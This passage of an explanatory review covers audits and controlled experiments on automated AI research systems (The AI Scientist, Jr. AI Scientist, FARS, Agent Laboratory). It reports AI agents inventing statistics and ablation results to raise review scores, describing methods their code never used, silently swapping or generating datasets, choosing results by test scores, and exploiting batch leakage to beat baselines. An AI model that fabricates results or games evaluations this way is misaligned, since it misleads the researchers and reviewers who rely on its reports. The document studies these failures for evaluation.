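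The auditors used the system's code for the rerun and mention no step to remove duplicates. With two operators, the numbers from 10 to 19 allow only 200 expressions, so 1,000 training examples would again cover nearly all of them. The lower scores show that the network struggles to fit larger answers within the same tolerance, but they don't measure how well either network handles new expressions.

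### Errors in the text, figures and settings

The auditors also found many smaller errors. Readers could have caught most of them by comparing the text with the plots.

| Error | Visible in the PDF? |
|---|---|
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who published it in 1997 | Yes, to anyone who knows the field |
| A caption describes falling validation accuracy, but the plot shows rising validation loss | Yes |
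| A caption gives an accuracy of about 84%, but the curve in the plot only reaches about 40% | Yes |
| The text denies that larger embeddings consistently help, but the plot shows gains that level off | Yes |
| A caption compares several dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), but the plot shows only the best setting | Yes |
| The introduction mentions nested expressions, but the data had none | No |
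| The settings include penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but the runs used 0.01 instead | No, confirming this takes the code |

The mistaken caption about validation loss matters little, since rising loss and falling accuracy both mean worse performance. The wrong penalty weights matter more, because the paper's central experiment compared different weights.

In its first announcement, Sakana AI gave the LSTM citation as an example of the system's "embarrassing" mistakes. The announcement didn't mention the overlap between training and test data, which Sakana AI described in the technical report that followed. The citation error is easier to explain to the public, but correcting it would not change the paper's results.

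### The developers' verdict

Yamada and colleagues, who audited the paper, had built the system that wrote it, so they had an interest in its success. To their credit, they published faults that outsiders would have had to find in the code. Despite these faults, they rated the paper's soundness as "good" and called it technically sound. They gave it 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and 4 out of 10 as a conference paper, a borderline reject. They wanted longer sequences, real-world tasks and direct tests of whether the penalty produces compositional representations.

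That verdict is hard to reconcile with their own findings that the penalty acted on a different part of the network from the one described, and that the test set could not measure the ability in the paper's title. A workshop for negative results can reasonably accept a small or inconclusive experiment, but only if the experiment could have shown the idea working. This one could not, so the workshop should have rejected the paper or sent it back for new experiments.

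Sakana AI said one purpose of the code review was to ensure that the results were reproducible. The rerun suggests they were, since the baseline scored 85%, compared with about 84% in the paper. But the same leaky code will produce a similar score each time, so reproducing the score couldn't reveal that the test was invalid. The auditors found the leak by reading the function that generated the data. The developers acknowledge in a workshop abstract, *The AI Scientist-v2*, that verifying AI outputs takes a lot of time.

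According to a post on the blog Idle Words (2025), on the same website as the annotated copy, the paper got through review partly because workshops have lower standards, but they should still keep out clearly flawed work.

### The two rejected papers

The other two submissions had more obvious faults, and their reviewers caught many of them. One paper studied how wrong labels in training data affect a classifier's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It scored 3 out of 10, a clear rejection, in both published reviews. One reviewer noticed question marks where references should have been and thought the paper was an unfinished draft.

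The same reviewer couldn't tell how temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a classifier's confidence, had affected the study's results. The audit found that the system had written code for temperature scaling but never used it, yet the paper reported that the technique reduced calibration error "marginally". Yamada and colleagues suspect that the plan and the code led the writing model to describe the experiment as if it had been run. A reader of the PDF could see that the results were missing but would have needed the code to find out that the method had never been run.

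Other numbers in the paper were wrong. The text gave a calibration error of up to 0.35, but the plot showed about 0.24. The text also gave 100 passes through the training data, but the runs had used 20 or 30. The paper described results on an additional dataset of house numbers without showing any.

The pest-detection paper claimed to study "multi-dataset training", but the system had trained separate networks on satellite images, medical images and everyday objects, then drawn conclusions about recognising crop pests. An earlier version of the code was written to train one network on all three datasets, but it failed to run. The system settled on a version that ran without errors, and the paper still described the work as multi-dataset training. The paper also described a pest dataset of 25,126 images, although the experiments used only about 2,500.

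The developers gave both papers 3 out of 10 for a workshop and 2 for a conference. The workshop's reviewers disagreed about the pest paper, scoring it 3, 7 and 4. The reviewer who gave it a 3 found the term "multi-dataset training" unclear, partly because the datasets had different numbers of classes. The reviewer who gave it a 7 answered "Yes" under scientific rigour and listed multi-dataset training among the paper's contributions.

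## What do evaluators find when they check papers against code and logs?

The developers of Sakana AI's system themselves found the faults in its workshop papers, through an expert audit of three papers. In an expert audit, skilled people compare a paper's claims with the run artifacts or the literature. Other audits have examined papers from the first AI Scientist and two newer systems, Jr. AI Scientist and FARS.

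### An outside test of the first AI Scientist

Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart of the University of Siegen and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore had no part in building The AI Scientist. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), they ran the 2024 version themselves, so they could inspect every idea, script, result and manuscript. Baumgart, then a third-year bachelor's student with strong programming skills and basic knowledge of machine learning, set up the system and ran the experiments with GPT-4o as the language model.

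The topic was how to cut the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The team had to write the code template and supply two example ideas, and the system added ten more. The template trained a simple algorithm on MovieLens-100k, a small public dataset of film ratings, and measured the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings.

Five of the 12 ideas never produced a working experiment, because the system couldn't fix its coding errors and often cycled through flawed versions of the same script. The other seven each led to a manuscript. Four of these contained wrong or hallucinated numbers, and four had structural faults, such as missing figures, duplicated material or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript had five references, and only 5 of the 34 references across all seven dated from 2020 or later.

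The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, although it had rejected some ideas in earlier trials. One of the 12 was micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on a few examples at a time. The novelty check relied on keyword searches, and Beel and colleagues think it matched words without understanding the research behind them.

The system also changed very little code. The template had 6,260 characters, and the first round of changes added 529 on average, or about 8%. The next four rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. Character counts are a crude measure, since changing one digit can change the experiment, but these numbers suggest that the system mostly made small variations on what the team had given it.

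One manuscript presented an energy-saving algorithm as a success because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds and the predictions had become slightly more accurate. It did not discuss the increase in memory use, or whether a one-second difference was larger than the normal variation between runs.

### The cross-validation experiment

One of the team's own example ideas led to a script that ran without errors but tested almost nothing. The idea concerned cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. In the standard version, k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into k parts, or folds, train the model k times, each time holding out a different fold for testing, and average the scores. E-fold cross-validation saves energy by choosing a smaller number of folds, e, that still gives a reliable estimate.

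Testing this idea requires results for several values of e, and a full k-fold run on the same data for comparison. The system planned to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout, so the four conditions were the same experiment and any difference between them could only have come from chance. The script grew by 818 characters in the first round and by none in the next four, which is consistent with e never changing.

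The system also never re-ran the k-fold baseline, yet its results made e-fold look superior. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because e-fold can at best give a comparable result using less energy. Cross-validation only measures a model, so a lower error from fewer folds would be a different estimate and wouldn't make the recommender system better.

Beel and Baumgart were well placed to notice this because both had published on e-fold cross-validation. The generated manuscript cited none of the papers on the method, although Semantic Scholar listed some under that exact name. A reviewer who didn't know the method could easily have accepted the claim.

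The study used one template, one small dataset, one research topic and one language model, and a different template might have led to fewer crashes. Seven manuscripts are too few to establish an error rate, as the 95% confidence interval for four in seven is about 18% to 90%. But the faulty cross-validation experiment is enough to show that the system could complete an experiment, write it up and draw a conclusion without detecting that its main variable had never varied.

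### Jr. AI Scientist: developers check their own system

Jr. AI Scientist has the narrower task of trying to improve on a published paper's method, given the paper's source text and code. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues built it at the University of Tokyo from The AI Scientist-v2, and describe it in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). A coding agent, Claude Code, writes the programs. The system revises its method for up to 50 rounds until the method beats the original, then runs ablations and writes a paper.

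The developers chose three published papers as starting points, two of them by Miyai, and the system produced six new papers from each. For each starting point, a developer who knew the original work well read the drafts, checked them against the results and code, and picked the best one. The detailed audit covers only the three selected drafts, so it probably understates how many faults a typical draft contains. Selecting by an AI reviewer's scores would have led to a worse choice in at least one case. The selected extension of one paper scored 6, while drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.5 contained more false numbers and claims.

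Miyai and colleagues compared the unedited text with the code and results, without judging whether the work was important enough to publish. They found no invented references and no methods that leaked test data. They did find irrelevant citations, unclear descriptions of methods, claims that the figures didn't support, and accounts of extra experiments that the system had made up despite explicit instructions not to. Their notes in the margins show that some of these faults were serious.

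**Invented statistics.** One paper on out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs that belong to none of the categories a model knows) reported averages over three runs with different random seeds, but the system had run the experiment only once. The paper also reported p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a confidence interval for the improvement on each of four datasets. These statistics had no basis, because a single run gives no information about variation between runs.

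An earlier paper built on the same original was submitted to Agents4Science, where AI reviewers criticised it for reporting single runs without error bars. Miyai and colleagues don't link that criticism to the statistics in the later paper. But during development, they saw that when an AI reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the writing agent often made up the results, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it fuller, better-organised summaries of the real experiments helped more, but didn't eliminate the problem.

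Another paper, about detecting whether a language model had seen a text during training, had "A Multi-Scale Weighted Residual Approach" in its title. The multi-scale part was one of three weights in the paper's formula for the final score, but it was optional in the code, and the experiment didn't use it. Miyai and colleagues list this under ambiguous method descriptions, which is too mild, because the formula in the paper was not the one that produced the results.

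The third paper, also on out-of-distribution detection, reported an ablation without "spatial correlation", but the full method had never used spatial correlation. The table therefore listed the same method twice, with identical scores of 91.89% and 29.75% in both rows. The paper attributed the match to other components already capturing most of the spatial structure. A reader might have been suspicious of the identical rows but would have needed the code to find the reason.

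The paper with the invented statistics had a similar problem. It reported that performance fell from 93.0% to 92.1% when the weights of the training losses were fixed, and concluded that changing them over time improved the results. But the experiment had run the schedule of weights in reverse instead of fixing them. A reversed schedule might do harm, so the drop doesn't show that the original schedule was better than fixed weights.

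The system's prompts may have encouraged some of the exaggeration. One included instructions to check for biased readings of plots, but later to suggest more compelling wording "instead of flagging claims as overstated". The general writing instructions called for truthful reporting but prohibited a limitations section. These faults therefore don't show what the same model would have written under stricter instructions.

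### False improvements during development

Miyai and colleagues also describe a fault they often saw while developing the system. In one out-of-distribution task, the evaluation code processed images in batches that contained either only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The coding agent wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. These statistics depended on which kind of image the batch contained, so they gave the methods information about the right answer. In real use, a batch could contain both kinds, and the methods would lose this advantage.

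According to Miyai and colleagues, a specialist would recognise the error at once, but the system accepted the code because it ran and beat the baseline. They expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve. A more capable agent may understand the evaluation better, but a search that rewards higher scores will still favour such shortcuts unless another part of the system rules them out.

### FARS: an integrity audit of 140 papers

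The company Analemma built FARS to choose research questions, run experiments and write papers without human help. In its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Analemma asked experts to review the papers, and Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the findings in *FARS*. The company published both weak and strong papers, with their code, logs and results, so this audit shows a system's ordinary output better than an audit of a few selected papers would.

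The company chose 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, and 55 took part. Most of the 88 were PhD students, and all had reviewed papers before. The 55 picked papers that matched their interests, with at most three reviewers per paper, and wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers in March and April 2026. Their instructions were not to assume good faith, to check the papers' claims against the code, logs and raw outputs, and to look for eight kinds of fault.

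The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 17.7% of reviews gave a 6, the threshold for acceptance, and none gave more. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one review. Among the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6.

Reviewers formally flagged an integrity problem in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). They were supposed to flag only deception or claims that the artifacts contradicted, and to treat ordinary poor methods as weaknesses. Tang and colleagues also had a language model classify the written comments. By this broader measure, 124 reviews (44.0%) described at least one of the eight faults.

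| Fault described in the review | Reviews | Also contained a formal flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or confounded experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Vague or poorly reasoned writing | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that were invented or did not match the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated, untraceable or selectively reported results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
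| References that were invented or did not support the claim | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

The faults in experimental design included unfair comparisons and omitted unfavourable runs. Only about a third of the reviews that described such faults contained a formal flag. But omitting an unfavourable run can mislead a reader as much as a false number does, so the flags alone understate the problems. The last column is only a rough guide to how seriously reviewers took each fault, because a reviewer could describe one fault and raise the flag over another.

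### How much did the FARS reviewers miss?

Nobody had a complete list of the papers' faults to compare with the reviews, so the data can't support Tang and colleagues' claim that the audit "reliably" caught the most serious ones. Reviewers also seem to have disagreed often. The 140 papers had about two reviews each on average. If the 39 flagged papers had the same average, they would have received about 79 reviews. Only 47 reviews contained a flag, so in roughly four out of ten reviews of flagged papers, the reviewer raised no formal concern.

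One paper, on choosing which layers of a language model should attend to the whole text, received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, among the best in the collection, but one reviewer flagged a problem with the artifacts. Analemma later posted the paper on a public preprint server after people had checked its facts, citations and consistency with the artifacts. The company left the experiments and results unchanged. Tang and colleagues describe this check in general terms but don't explain how it settled the reviewer's concern.

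The true share of papers with integrity problems is probably higher than 27.9%. Some flags may have been mistaken, but 45 of the papers had only one reviewer, and a second might have found more problems.

Flags were much more common in reviews with low ratings, appearing in 43.5% of reviews that gave a 0 and 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that integrity violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. However, the same person gave the rating and raised the flag, and a reviewer who finds a fabricated result is likely to give a low rating. Some highly rated papers may therefore have problems that their reviewers missed.

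### Which faults faded and which persisted?

| System | Who checked | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Outside researchers | All 7 that the system finished, from 12 ideas |
| Jr. AI Scientist | The system's developers | 3 that they selected from 18 |
| FARS | 55 reviewers recruited by the developers | 140 of 166 |

Crashed experiments are less of a problem in the newer systems, at least in the finished papers. Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly repairs its code, and FARS gives its agents a tested software environment. But both audits began with completed papers, so they don't show how many experiments failed along the way.

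Placeholder text and missing sections also became less prominent. FARS papers scored higher for presentation than for soundness or contribution. Jr. AI Scientist still made some mistakes of this kind, and one of its papers referred readers to comparisons in an empty appendix.

Whether a system invents references depends more on its design than on its age. Beel and colleagues complained that references were few, old and often irrelevant, but not that any were invented. Jr. AI Scientist invented some during development, until its developers made it take new entries from Semantic Scholar. It then cited real papers but sometimes in the wrong context, partly because it had worked from their abstracts.

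More recent systems still invent references. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran an automated audit of 75 papers from five systems. For the worst system, 21% of references matched no real publication. Their own system, ScientistOne, which retrieves papers from scholarly databases and reads them in full, had no such references among 337.

Mismatches between text and code appear in all three audits. The first AI Scientist reported on a variable that had never changed, Jr. AI Scientist described components that it hadn't used, and FARS reviewers found methods that differed from the code. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, the description matched the code in 14 of 15 papers from ScientistOne, but in only 20% to 80% of papers from the four other systems. The test was lenient, since a paper failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm. A language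 model made these judgements, so the percentages are less certain than those from a careful human reading would be.

AI systems also continued to overinterpret their results. The first AI Scientist presented a one-second difference as a success, Jr. AI Scientist explained an effect that didn't exist, and reviewers complained of overinterpretation in 17.7% of the FARS reviews.

The faults that faded probably did so because software can easily detect them. A crash produces an error message, a text search can find a placeholder, and a database search can reveal that a reference doesn't exist. The system can then try again. But when a paper describes a component that the code never used, no program fails. To find the mistake, a person or another model has to read the text and the code together and understand both.

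The audits don't show how quickly any fault is becoming rarer. Beel and colleagues found wrong numbers in four of seven papers (57%), while 21 of the 282 FARS reviews (7%) described fabricated, untraceable or selectively reported results. These percentages aren't comparable because one is a share of papers and the other is a share of reviews. The definitions, research topics and reviewers also differed.

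### Outside audits and developers' own

Of these audits, only the one by Beel and colleagues came from people with no stake in an automated research system. Developers can influence an audit's result by choosing which papers to check and what counts as a fault. The company behind FARS wrote the review standard, and two of the named reviewers, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, also helped develop the system. Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne around the principle that every claim should be traceable to evidence, and their audit tests for the same thing, so its strong results are unsurprising.

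But developers can also see things that outsiders can't. Miyai and colleagues, who developed Jr. AI Scientist, found made-up ablations in its drafts by following the text from one revision to the next and comparing it with the actual results. They published these failures even though they reflected badly on their own system, which makes their account more credible. Their assurance that the three selected papers contained no leaked test data is harder to accept without an outside check, because developers would hope for that finding.

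Outsiders can repeat such checks only if the necessary files are available. Tang and colleagues released the FARS papers, their code and logs, and all but six of the reviews. Many other papers can't be checked this way. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 code repositories from another automated research system but had to exclude 92, mostly because the datasets or trained models were unavailable.

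## How do automated research systems bias their own experiments?

An audit can show that a finished paper is wrong, but often not what led the system to the error or whether it would happen again. A controlled experiment can help answer both questions, because researchers change one condition at a time and run the system repeatedly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes four such experiments, which tested whether automated research systems choose easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), train on test data, report only flattering metrics, or use test scores to decide which results to report.

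The researchers ran The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that reviews literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. Agent Laboratory's developers meant it to assist human researchers, but it can also run on its own. Both systems used their default language models, except that The AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini because its default coding model was no longer supported.

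### A task with hidden rules

Language models are trained on much of the public web, including well-known benchmarks and the papers about them. A system that does well on a well-known benchmark may be remembering the answers, and one that chooses an easy benchmark may just be choosing the most popular. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that the models were very unlikely to have seen.

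Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels the row "accept" if it meets all of several conditions and "reject" otherwise. A condition can concern how many times a shape appears, the colour at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two symbols comes first.

Suppose the rule is "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The row red triangle, blue square, green triangle, red triangle, yellow circle is then labelled "accept". If the fourth symbol were a blue triangle, the row would still have three triangles, but it would be labelled "reject". The research system gets thousands of labelled rows but not the rule, and has to design and train a program that predicts the labels of new rows.

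### Which benchmarks did the systems choose?

For the first experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one respect: a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the systems to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was an invented "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. They also ran the experiment without these scores.

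Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four of the 20 benchmarks on its list. With scores shown, it chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs and took the first four in 82.4% of those. Without scores, it took the first four in 79.6% of 927 runs. A random choice of four would produce that result about once in 4,845 tries. The order was random, so this didn't favour easy benchmarks, but it would make the results depend on how someone had arranged the list.

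The AI Scientist-v2 made easier choices more often when it was shown the scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores and 1,000 without them, and did not run the experiments. Without the scores, its choices were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% from the easiest. With the scores, the share from the easiest level rose to 47.1%, while the share from the second-hardest fell from 18.2% to 9.0% and the share from the hardest fell from 23.3% to 15.9%.

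This shift is too large to be chance, but the instructions may have encouraged it. The systems were told to justify their choice partly by how the benchmarks matched their "algorithm's strengths". A person given that instruction might also choose datasets on which earlier methods had done well. An easy benchmark also isn't always the most flattering choice. It makes a high accuracy more likely, but the systems were also told to show improvements over previous scores, and high scores are harder to beat.

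Only 350 of the 1,000 ideas generated with the scores named any benchmarks, although the instructions required it. When an idea named none, the system sometimes made up a dataset later.

### Did they train on the test data?

Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the labels in a correctly labelled dataset with 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples. In some runs they flipped labels in all three parts, and in others only in the validation and test sets. They did not tell the systems that any labels had been changed.

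If 20% of the test labels are flipped, even a program that applies the rule perfectly will match only 80% of them, and if 30% are flipped, it will match only 70%. A row of symbols doesn't show whether its label was flipped, so a score well above these limits means the program had access to the test labels or the system didn't use the test set as supplied.

Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no case of training on the test data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71%, and its code showed that it had used only a subset of the benchmark. A one-point excess can easily arise by chance on a smaller test set. In another run, it replaced the benchmark with data it had generated itself, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper mentioned the change.

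The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them. In these runs, too, it had cut down the supplied data or generated its own, and the papers did not always disclose this. A reader who saw a perfect score next to a previous best of 70% or 80% would have taken it for a breakthrough, even though the two scores came from different data.

These substitutions were more common than the experiment's main result suggests, and they can do as much damage as leakage. A system that generates its own data also has to keep the training and test sets separate, which the workshop paper that passed review failed to do. The trap can't reliably detect this kind of overlap because only the supplied dataset contains the flipped labels.

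Twenty runs are also too few to rule out peeking. A system that peeked in 17% of its runs would still have about a 2.5% chance of never peeking in 20. Agent Laboratory's results are especially weak evidence of good conduct, because five of its runs scored within half a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing on this task.

*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, the summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), one of the researchers, states that the systems "peek at test data during training". The leakage experiment doesn't support that claim. The summary may mean that the systems use test scores to select results, which Luo and colleagues did find, but that happens after training.

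### Which metrics did they report?

A system could also make its results look better by computing several metrics and reporting only the highest. To test this, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally reasonable, so that there would be no good scientific reason to prefer one. They defined

SWA = Σ sᵢ · cᵢ / Σ sᵢ

CWA = Σ kᵢ · cᵢ / Σ kᵢ

SWA is shape-weighted accuracy and CWA is colour-weighted accuracy. For row i, sᵢ is the number of different shapes, kᵢ is the number of different colours, and cᵢ is 1 if the program's prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all rows in the test set.

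Suppose a test set has two rows. The first has four shapes and one colour, and the program gets it right. The second has one shape and four colours, and the program gets it wrong. Ordinary accuracy is 50%, but SWA is 4/5, or 80%, and CWA is 1/5, or 20%.

Luo and colleagues then made the two metrics diverge by flipping labels in the test set. Flipping the labels of 30% of the rows that contained all four shapes lowered SWA more than CWA, and doing the same to rows with all four colours lowered CWA more. When they checked this with a simple program, the metrics differed by about three points in the first case and five in the second. A system that reported whichever metric looked better should have favoured CWA in the first case and SWA in the second.

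Neither system consistently chose the more flattering metric. When the instructions listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering metric. According to the logs, it chose SWA while planning the research, before it had any results. When the instructions listed CWA first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only SWA, which was more flattering in those runs, but three out of ten such runs is too few to distinguish from chance.

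The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and only SWA in two, when SWA was the less flattering metric. In the remaining 16 it reported neither, using measures such as training loss or one it had devised. Training loss measures how well a program fits the examples it learned from, so it can't replace a test score. The instructions loosely asked for metrics "like" CWA and SWA, but they also required test results on the metrics provided.

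Luo and colleagues concluded that the choices were arbitrary rather than deliberately favourable. That fits the results, but the experiment doesn't show whether the substitute metrics made the work look better. Arbitrary choices also make papers hard to compare when they report different metrics.

### Did test scores decide which results to report?

The last experiment concerned post-hoc selection, which means running many variants and reporting the one that happened to score best, without saying so. In both systems, a language model judges several experiments and decides which to take further. Agent Laboratory gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1 and takes the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist-v2 compares all the candidates together and picks one. In both cases, the model has access to the test results when it chooses.

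Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system, and from each project's logs they chose five experiments that ranked clearly from best to worst. Candidate 1 was best on the training, validation and test data, and candidate 5 was worst on all three. They then copied each set and reversed only the test scores, so that candidate 1 had the worst test score and candidate 5 the best. If the selection step relied on validation scores, as it should, this change would not affect its choice.

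They presented each set to the system's selection step ten times, which gave 200 choices per condition.

| Candidate, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
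| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores changed both systems' choices, but affected The AI Scientist-v2 much more. It had never picked candidate 5 from the original sets, but picked it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still picked candidate 1 more often than any other. The difference may be because The AI Scientist-v2 compares the candidates side by side, where a high test score stands out.

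Some of the movement away from candidate 1 has an innocent explanation. A model that does well on validation data but badly on test data may have a bug, and a careful researcher might set it aside until someone had checked it. But that doesn't justify choosing candidate 5. Its test score was far better than its training and validation scores, which is just as suspicious. Choosing it also meant relying on the test score, which should have played no part in the decision.

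The 200 choices per condition came from only 20 projects, so they were not independent, and the published significance tests overstate the certainty. But The AI Scientist-v2's rise from 0% to 49% is hard to attribute to a few odd projects. This result is the most serious of the four because the problem affects even a system that never trains on its test data. It also makes the possible use of test scores in Sakana AI's image-classifier run more worrying.

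### How much can selection inflate a score?

Luo and colleagues measured which candidates the systems chose, not how much the choice inflated the scores in finished papers. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose a system tries ten variants of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them all on 1,000 examples. Chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of

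√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

If the ten errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of them is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected excess is therefore

1.54 × 1.45 ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

The paper would report an average of about 72.2% for a method whose real accuracy is 70%. Many machine-learning papers present an improvement of that size as a success. If the system also tests a baseline once, and the baseline is as good as the variants, one of the ten variants will still score highest about ten times in eleven, because all eleven methods are equally likely to do so.

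With 100 variants, the average excess would be about 3.6 points. With ten variants and 10,000 test examples, it would be 0.7 points, so a larger test set helps a lot. The experiment with flipped labels could reveal a program that had learned the test labels, but an excess that small from choosing among variants would be hard to notice.

In practice, variants usually share most of their code and are scored on the same test, so they tend to get the same examples wrong. If half of the variance in their scores were shared, the excess from ten variants would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so the one with the best test score is often better than average. Its score is still likely to be too high, but part of its lead is real. Ten is a modest number for these systems, though. For its workshop submissions, The AI Scientist-v2 had a budget of 57 attempts over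 the four stages of a run.

The remedy is to hide the test scores from the selection step, which is simple to program. Luo and colleagues recommend that developers check their own systems for such faults. They also tested whether logs and code help an auditor find them.

### Does "bias" imply intent?

In statistics, a bias is an error that tends in one direction, whatever its cause. Post-hoc selection fits this definition because it pushes reported scores upwards. Agent Laboratory tends to take the first four benchmarks in a list, which is a bias towards position but doesn't systematically improve the results. Both can occur without any intention to deceive.

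The reversed test scores show that the selection step used information it should have ignored, but not why. The model may not have treated test scores as off limits, or it may have taken a high score as a sign of a good experiment. Repeating the experiment with an explicit instruction to ignore test scores would show whether the instruction is enough to prevent this. Whatever the reason, the developers bear much of the responsibility, since they built a selection step that had access to those scores.

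The undisclosed datasets come closer to concealment, because the logs recorded a reason for a change that the paper left out. But an omission can happen when one step of a system makes a decision and a later step writes the text without any record of it. To infer intent, an auditor would need evidence that the system had represented the change as something to hide, and Luo and colleagues don't report any.

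Training may also bias models towards reporting success, without any intent to mislead. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a post by researchers who made four attempts at autonomous research, describes models that declared success despite clear failures. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness.

One of their attempts shows that a system can also report a failure openly. The system tested whether a method for catching false statements by language models could also detect jailbreaks. The method looks for inconsistency among a model's answers. It failed because well-trained models refuse harmful requests in very similar words, and the method treats consistency as a sign of safety. The system then changed its question to why the method fails, and Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper after a check of its code. Changing the question after seeing the results is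 legitimate if the paper discloses the change.

### Do the results apply to current agents?

Luo and colleagues tested two systems from 2025 and warn against extending the results to others. Developers have since moved to much stronger language models. Some of Agent Laboratory's runs scored no better than guessing, probably because the system programmed poorly. A current agent would be less likely to fail at this task or to replace the original data because it was inconvenient.

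The benchmark results are the least likely to carry over to real research, where datasets have names, reputations and published descriptions, and a language model usually knows which ones a field expects. In this experiment, the model had only random letters and, at most, a score. This was necessary to separate difficulty from popularity, but it also removed the information a model would use to choose sensibly.

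Post-hoc selection depends more on the design of the system. A stronger model may be less likely to use the test scores, but it can also try more variants in the same time, which inflates the reported result more if it does use them. The experiment was also an unusual case, because its candidates had exactly opposite rankings on validation and test data, which real candidates seldom do. More often, several variants have nearly equal validation scores, and a small difference in test scores could then decide the choice without anyone noticing. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

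Later work found related problems in newer agents but did not repeat these four tests. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a paper from ICML 2026, examined 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other frontier models, the results looked right but came from faulty reasoning that broke down when the conditions changed. Eight attempts are too few to rank the models. A check of the final answer alone would have passed the flawed attempts, and removing test scores from the selection step would not have corrected their reasoning.

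## Are the ideas in AI-generated papers new?

An AI-generated paper can report sound experiments truthfully and still present an old idea as new. Its code and logs won't show this, so someone has to find the earlier work and recognise the same idea in it.

### How the systems check for novelty

Automated research systems usually do this with a keyword search of a database such as Semantic Scholar, followed by a language model's yes-or-no verdict.

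The search depends on wording, so it can miss earlier work that describes the same idea under a different name. For example, a system might propose "progressive fragment learning", in which a model updates itself after every small group of training examples. This is mini-batch training, a standard technique, but papers on it don't contain the invented name. If the search misses those papers, the language model can't compare the idea with them.

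In a test by Beel and colleagues, the first AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas as novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) report in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that the novelty check in a Stanford University research agent removed only about 1% of the agent's ideas, which would be reasonable if nearly all of them were new.

### What experts found when they looked for a source

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that the idea in each AI-generated research document was copied, and to look for the source. In earlier studies, experts judged how novel an idea seemed, which doesn't require a search.

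Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the 50 documents with the Stanford agent, and the other 14 were examples that the developers of that agent and of The AI Scientist had published. For the 36 new proposals, 12 experts each picked the three out of five that best matched their expertise. They often spent more than an hour on one document.

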